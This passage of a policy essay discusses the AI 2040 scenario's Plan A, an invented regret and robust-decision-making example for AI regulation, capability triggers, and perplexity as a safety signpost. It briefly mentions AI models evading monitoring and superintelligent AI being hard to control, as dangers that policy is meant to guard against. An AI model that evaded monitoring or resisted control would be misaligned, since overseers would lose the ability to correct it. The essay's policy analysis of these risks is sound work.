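The plan has countries build far more data centres during the slowdown. This counterintuitive policy is the best example of what a one-page proposal would probably have missed. AI has to improve somewhat during the slowdown, because more capable AIs can do more of the safety research. The plan relies on more chips for that improvement because inspectors can count them, whereas better algorithms can leak to secret projects.

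If the deal collapsed, the countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they signed it, and would probably start racing again. Tom Davidson, a researcher who criticised this part of the plan, calls the stockpile of computing power "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times the computing power would make research about 10 times faster, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about five weeks.

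*AI 2040* proposes fitting the new data centres with self-destruct switches that both countries can use. In case somebody tampers with the switches, America would also build its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would expect the other to seize its data centres, so it would destroy them first. Both would be left with roughly the computing power they had at the start. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, lists this among the conclusions that would have been surprising a year earlier, before the writing began.

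The remedy has its own problems. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the money were good enough. Kokotajlo admits that using the switches in peacetime would crash the economy. That should discourage anyone from using them lightly, but it also gives each government a powerful threat against the other in disputes unrelated to AI.

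Writing out the plan also led to estimates of how much openness would help secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares three levels of secrecy. With total research transparency, outsiders would see about 90% of the information that matters for safety, but secret projects could use about 38% of all progress in AI. If a select group of auditors saw everything and passed on only reports, outsiders would get 40% of the information and secret projects 24% of the progress. With the strictest secrecy, the figures would be 0% and 7%. These are rough guesses, and the 38% assumes that algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress. Still, a government can now debate whether total transparency's 50 percentage points more information than auditing is worth 14 points more leakage, a tradeoff that a general call for transparency leaves out.

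### Predictions, hopes and plot

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise drafts, and he published his remaining objections when the scenario came out. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't distinguish what its authors want from what they included for realism. Ngo would prefer a slower handover of power to AIs than the scenario describes. A reader who shares that preference can't tell whether the authors consider 2040 the best date or only the best one that governments would accept.

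*AI 2040* states that the adoption of Plan A is a recommendation and that its effects are predictions. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when that is to its advantage. This is a sensible way to test the plan against opponents but a poor way to test it against the government that has to carry it out, because no election or lobbying campaign in the story makes American officials abandon it.

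The rule also doesn't cover everything in the story. Alexander says superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the trusted AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. So the most prominent number in the scenario is partly a storytelling device. Ngo recommended removing the dates. Mowshowitz replies that critics would have mocked the plan for having none, which is probably true. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, points readers to a supplement that separates the realistic parts from the aspirational ones. The supplement only helps people who open it, and the scenario alone is 90 pages long. Marking each major event in the text as a forecast, a recommendation or a plot device would help more readers.

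Some of the boldest passages in AI 2040 count as predictions under the authors' own rule. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and the share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Fees on computing power and robots fund a dividend for every American adult, which reaches about $1 million a year by 2035. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that growth of 50% in a single year is possible outside "science fantasy". The authors admit they are unsure of the figures.

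Readers can score only the chapters before the deal as ordinary forecasts, as they can the predictions in *AI 2027*. The later predictions depend on the United States adopting Plan A. If it never does, nobody will find out whether the dividend would have reached $1 million, and a bad outcome under another plan won't show that Plan A would have worked. But reviewers can test some of the plan's components now. For example, engineers can try to build the devices for monitoring data centres without waiting for a treaty, and Alexander thinks they could have the devices ready in one to two years.

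### One story or many futures

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that *AI 2040* needed too many unlikely things to go right, then decided that this was because the problem is hard. Both reactions are reasonable, since both sound and flawed plans look improbable when spelled out in detail.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all proposed policies are sound, and writers can produce a plausible success story for 95% of the sound ones and, because they choose the events, for 60% of the flawed ones. Passing then raises the chance that a policy is sound from 50% to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%. Scenario scrutiny is therefore useful for rejecting bad plans, but passing it is only a weak reason to adopt a particular plan.

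The comparison with the other plans is also uneven. The stories about them are shorter, and their author said in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project that they had less detail and ambiguous endings. It's hard to know whether this favors Plan A. The extra detail gave Plan A more chances to fail, but it also gave readers a vivid success to remember, with nothing comparable for Plan S.

Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, says that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or low-quality implementation. *Five counterintuitive insights* partly supports this. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if countries carry out a ten-year version as the story describes, 50% for a crude slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% for no slowdown. Lifland's figure for Plan A is much lower, at 42%, probably in large part because it covers the many ways governments might carry out the plan badly.

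A supplement puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. Even if every collapse ended in disaster, Plan A would still beat racing on the 95% and 20% estimates if the deal had more than a 21% chance of holding, since 0.95 × 0.21 is about 0.20. This is a sign that the case for Plan A is robust, but only to uncertainty about whether the deal will hold. All these numbers come from people who expect superintelligence soon and think it would be very dangerous. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more on what happens if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. In that case, the slowdown might delay useful inventions without preventing any harm.

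Robust decision making would vary many such assumptions, and the AI Futures Project has done a little of this by hand. When the group imagined the deal collapsing, it changed the plan to limit the damage, which made the plan more robust to that failure. For dangers the group didn't write about, the scenario only describes the plan in more detail. The group seems to agree that more scenarios are needed. The day after publication, its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) asked other people to write scenarios for competing plans and for versions of Plan A with different assumptions, such as one that limits computing power instead of algorithms.

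Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. He gives the example of Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans attacked from the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost.

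The AI Futures Project has taken criticism of its scenario seriously. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens in American regulation until the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret this, because strong domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also conceded that Ngo might be right that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race with China. In August the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation. When Kokotajlo testified to senators in September, he recommended two measures that Congress could require without waiting for China: making AI companies more transparent, and cutting the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to about 10%.

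## One AI policy choice worked through with each method

*AI 2040* follows one plan through one future. A government choosing among several policies can also ask how each would do in several futures, as the water planners did. The example below is invented, and its numbers only illustrate how the methods work.

A government has to decide how to regulate companies that train the most advanced AI models. It could impose strict controls now, such as a licence for every large training run. It could wait until the danger is clearer. Or it could adopt staged powers, with light rules now and tougher ones once AI reaches a set level of capability.

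In the slow future, AI progress stalls for years. In the steady future, AI keeps improving and spreading without a sudden jump. In the takeoff future, AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The table gives each policy's loss, which combines the harm from AI with the cost of the policy, so lower is better. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Takeoff | Largest regret |
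|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls now | 30 (30) | 25 (5) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 30 (10) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Staged powers | 8 (8) | 20 (0) | 55 (15) | 15 |

A minister who had read only the takeoff story would choose strict controls, and one who had read only the slow story would wait. If the other story came true, the first minister would have a regret of 30 and the second a regret of 60. Staged powers are the best policy only in the steady future, but their regret never exceeds 15. A minister would see this advantage only by comparing the futures, not by adding detail to either story.

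Officials don't have to agree on all nine losses. Strict controls would have the smallest maximum regret if their loss in the slow future were below 15, or if the loss from staged powers in a takeoff were above 70. The officials should therefore spend most of their time on how much would be lost through early controls if progress stalled, and how much harm staged powers would allow in a takeoff.

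### Where probabilities still matter

Maximum regret ignores how likely each future is. Suppose the officials are sure that progress won't stall, and let p be the chance of a takeoff:

Expected loss of strict controls = 25 + 15p

Expected loss of staged powers = 20 + 35p

The two are equal when p is 25%. Above that, strict controls have the lower expected loss.

Dropping the slow future from the table above also changes the choice under regret from staged powers to strict controls, because strict controls then have a maximum regret of 5, against 15 for staged powers. Leaving a future off the list can therefore have the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Britain's health department left out one future, "Slow Burn", when it tested its strategies.

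If the slow future has a 20% chance, the chance of takeoff needed to justify strict controls rises to 42%. Officials who put the chance of takeoff anywhere from 5% to 40% could then all support staged powers. Waiting is the best choice only for people who think a stall is very likely. If the chance of takeoff is above about 15%, waiting has a higher expected loss than staged powers, however the remaining probability is divided.

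Some disagreements remain. Someone who gives a takeoff a 50% chance and a stall 10% should prefer strict controls, which have an expected loss of 33 against about 36 for staged powers, but someone who gives a takeoff a 10% chance should not. No method can make both of them right, so forecasts are still useful when people's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold where the preferred policy changes.

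### Powers that arrive too late

The loss of 55 assumes that the tougher rules take effect in time. If they arrive too late, the loss in a takeoff might be 90. Staged powers would then have a maximum regret of 50, and strict controls would have the smallest maximum regret, at 30. If the slow future is impossible, strict controls would also have a lower expected loss than staged powers once the chance of a takeoff exceeded 9%, instead of 25%.

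In robust decision making (RDM), the next step is to revise the strategy to fix its weakness. Most of the delay comes from passing a law, so the government could pass it now and leave the tougher powers dormant. Suppose this adds 3 points to the loss in every future but prevents the delay. The losses would be 11, 23 and 58, and the largest regret would be 18.

Adaptive pathways turn this into a rule: the warning must be longer than the lead time. If the sea rises at a constant rate, planners can subtract the expected rise from the tipping point. A capability that keeps doubling requires division:

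Trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If a capability doubles every 4 months and a law takes 18 months, the capability will double 4.5 times before the law takes effect. Since 2^4.5 is about 23, the trigger for starting the law must be set at about 1/23 of the dangerous level for the law to take effect in time.

If AI becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), the trigger for starting on a law that takes 18 months would be tasks of about 7 hours. METR's measurement had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, so a government that started then would have had about 15 of the 18 months it needed.

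It is hard to persuade a parliament to act against an AI system that has only 4% of the dangerous level of capability. Two triggers would help, one to start work on the law and a later one to bring the tougher rules into force. If ministers needed only two months to use powers they already had, the second trigger could be set at about 71% of the dangerous level.

Delays in measurement also matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November that the company had still not released in early December. A government that tested only released models could therefore be nearly four months behind, which is almost another doubling. To allow for that delay, the trigger would have to fall to about 1/45. Officials would also lose eight months if the dangerous level were a quarter of what they think it is.

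A small version of RDM can show when the 1/23 trigger fails. People have estimated that METR's task length doubles every 3, 4, 5.5 or 7 months. Combining these four doubling times with lead times of 6, 12, 18 and 24 months gives 16 futures.

| Doubling time | Months of warning | Lead times that are short enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.5 | 6 and 12 months |
| 4 months | 18 | 6, 12 and (just) 18 months |
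| 5.5 months | about 25 | All four |
| 7 months | 31.5 | All four |

The trigger fails in three futures, all with a doubling time of 4 months or less and a lead time of 18 months or more. Four futures fall within those limits, so the limits have 100% coverage and 75% density. A government can't easily change how fast AI improves, but it can prepare a faster way to pass laws. In this example, a procedure that never took more than 12 months would prevent every failure.

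### Perplexity as a signpost

A trigger also needs a metric, and perplexity is one candidate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are:

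Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

Perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it better. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for similar limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This approach resembles an adaptive pathway, with a trigger for stopping and a condition for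 starting again.

Perplexity has two advantages. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI has tested its models since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of their training. That gives a record going back to 2022. A developer also knows a model's loss before the later stages of training, so perplexity can give some warning.

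But the warning time can shrink quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

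Suppose a loss of 0.70 is the dangerous level and a law takes 18 months. A planner using the old rate would have set the trigger at 0.733. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.733 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so the planner would have needed a trigger of about 0.93 to get 18 months of warning. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had already passed that trigger, with a loss of about 0.91.

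The acceleration itself is uncertain, since OpenAI published figures for only 13 models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

A worse problem is that perplexity misses much of AI's progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that period, AI went from completing software tasks that take people minutes to completing ones that take hours. Most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A government tracking only perplexity would have concluded that AI had improved little.

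### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit, listed in oaoage's Japanese summary of the reply, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A cap on loss would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

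The summary includes figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own code. Kaplan's figures are good evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so their positions are closer than they appear.

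In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap by studying 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. That is 52% of the overall rate, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would transfer neatly, especially if companies put all their effort into other kinds of training once they reached the cap.

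Even halving the pace would help. If task length doubled every 7.7 months instead of every 4, the trigger for an 18-month law could rise from 1/23 to about 1/5 of the dangerous level. But a company that wanted to avoid the cap might be able to raise its model's perplexity artificially. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in text, yet it could be extremely capable.

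A fixed threshold for computing power, a common alternative, catches fewer of the models that matter as companies learn to do more with the same amount. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, often far fewer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, though it also counts later training.

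Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for the recent acceleration at Anthropic showed.

A government that uses several signposts needs a rule for combining them. Suppose that each of three signposts has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 70% chance of detecting a real danger, and that their errors are independent. If any one signpost is enough to trigger action, the chance of a false alarm is 27% and the chance of detecting the danger is 97%. If two are required, the figures are about 3% and 78%. The government could start work on a law, which takes fairly few resources, after one signpost is triggered, and halt training only after two are. But the errors would probably not be independent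 if all three measurements came from the same company.

It also matters who takes the measurements. Pachocki wants companies to agree on ways to check one another's safety claims. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Outsiders would be more credible, because a company close to a limit has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

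### From the example to AI policy

A real analysis would replace the three futures with thousands of simulated ones, an approach RDM's developers call exploratory modelling. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application that could be a template for AI, because it also concerned how a new technology spreads.

In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated people and firms whose decisions affected the economy, which then affected later decisions. They searched the possible assumptions to produce 1,611 futures and picked out the five quantities that mattered most to the choice. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology got better or cheaper as more people used it, or users could learn about it by adopting it. Finally,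 they searched the full range of assumptions for counterexamples.

An AI version might simulate companies that decide how much to spend on safety, governments that pass laws after a delay, and rivals that copy new methods. Analysts could vary the doubling time, the lead time and the speed of copying, then look for the combinations in which staged powers fail.

Lempert argued in 2025 that experts should use several models rather than one, keep learning, and develop robust plans with decision-makers and the public. The argument is about rapid social change in general, but it applies well to AI. For example, AI might spread as slowly as earlier technologies in one model and automate research within a year in another.

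Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour policies that work across many futures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they doubt anyone can put useful probabilities on AI catastrophes. They recommend resilience, which means acting now to make society better at coping with whatever happens. Their suggestions include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for those who defend computer networks.

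They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few developers, partly because this would create single points of failure. If they are right, the table's figures for strict controls are too favorable. If strict controls lost 80 in a takeoff instead of 40, staged powers would do better in all three futures, and choosing between the two would not require a probability or a regret rule.

Some of their other ideas are less robust. They favour competition and models that anyone can download, but acknowledge that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that considered a takeoff a serious possibility could adopt the early warning systems immediately, but would have to think much harder about the open models.

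### Objections to the method

Nobody has a validated model of transformative AI, so the losses in a real table would be largely guesses, however many futures the analysts simulated. Analysts can still look for the point at which the choice changes. If that point is 70, it doesn't matter that people may be unable to say whether staged powers would lose 50 or 60 in a takeoff. If their estimates run from 40 to 90, the analysis can do little more than identify which estimate they need to argue about.

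The set of futures also contains hidden assumptions, as it did in the Colorado River case. The 1/23 trigger failed in 3 of 16 futures, or 19%. If the analysts added a doubling time of two months, the same trigger would fail in 6 of 20, or 30%.

Adding a policy to the list can also distort the result. Suppose the first table included an international pause, with losses of 60, 50 and 10. The best result in a takeoff would then be 10, so the largest regret for staged powers would rise to 45, while that for strict controls would stay at 30. Strict controls would now beat staged powers, even though the government does not choose the pause and none of the original losses has changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimising regret in 1954. Lobbyists could use this flaw to influence the outcome by proposing a policy that nobody intends to adopt.

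Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing, the norm of doing acceptably well across many futures, is a sound principle. RDM's developers define a robust strategy as one with "small regret" over a wide range of futures, but do not explain how small. In the first table, if small means 5 or less, strict controls meet the standard in two futures and the other policies in one each. If it means 10 or less, all three policies tie, and if it means 15 or less, staged powers win. Officials who set the limit after seeing the table can therefore decide which policy wins.

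They also worry that the norm may implicitly rely on probabilities. Counting the futures in which a policy does acceptably is mathematically the same as giving every future an equal chance and valuing acceptable outcomes at 1 and unacceptable ones at 0. That is awkward for a method designed for cases where nobody can agree on probabilities. RDM's developers can reply that they use the counts to show decision-makers the main trade-offs and leave the choice to them. But the decision-makers still need some way to choose, and a count of successes will influence them.

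Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an "acceptable" policy. In the 1960s, the researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule that takes robustness into account but still looks for the best policy. It considers every way of assigning probabilities to the futures and selects the policy that is best under the largest share of them. In the example, staged powers are best under about 63% of the assignments, strict controls under 30% and waiting under 7%. Starr's rule doesn't require a cutoff for how much regret counts as small. But it gives the same weight to an assignment in which a takeoff is nearly certain as to one in which it is nearly impossible, which few experts would accept.

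If robust satisficing is only a practical rule of thumb, whether to use it should depend on how well it has worked, but Mogensen and Thorstad consider RDM too new to have a suitable track record. A government writing an AI law cannot wait for one, but it can check whether its choice depends on the rule. In the example, staged powers also have the lowest average loss if the three futures are equally likely, about 28 compared with 32 for strict controls. But a minister who cares only about avoiding the worst possible loss would choose strict controls, which never lose more than 40.
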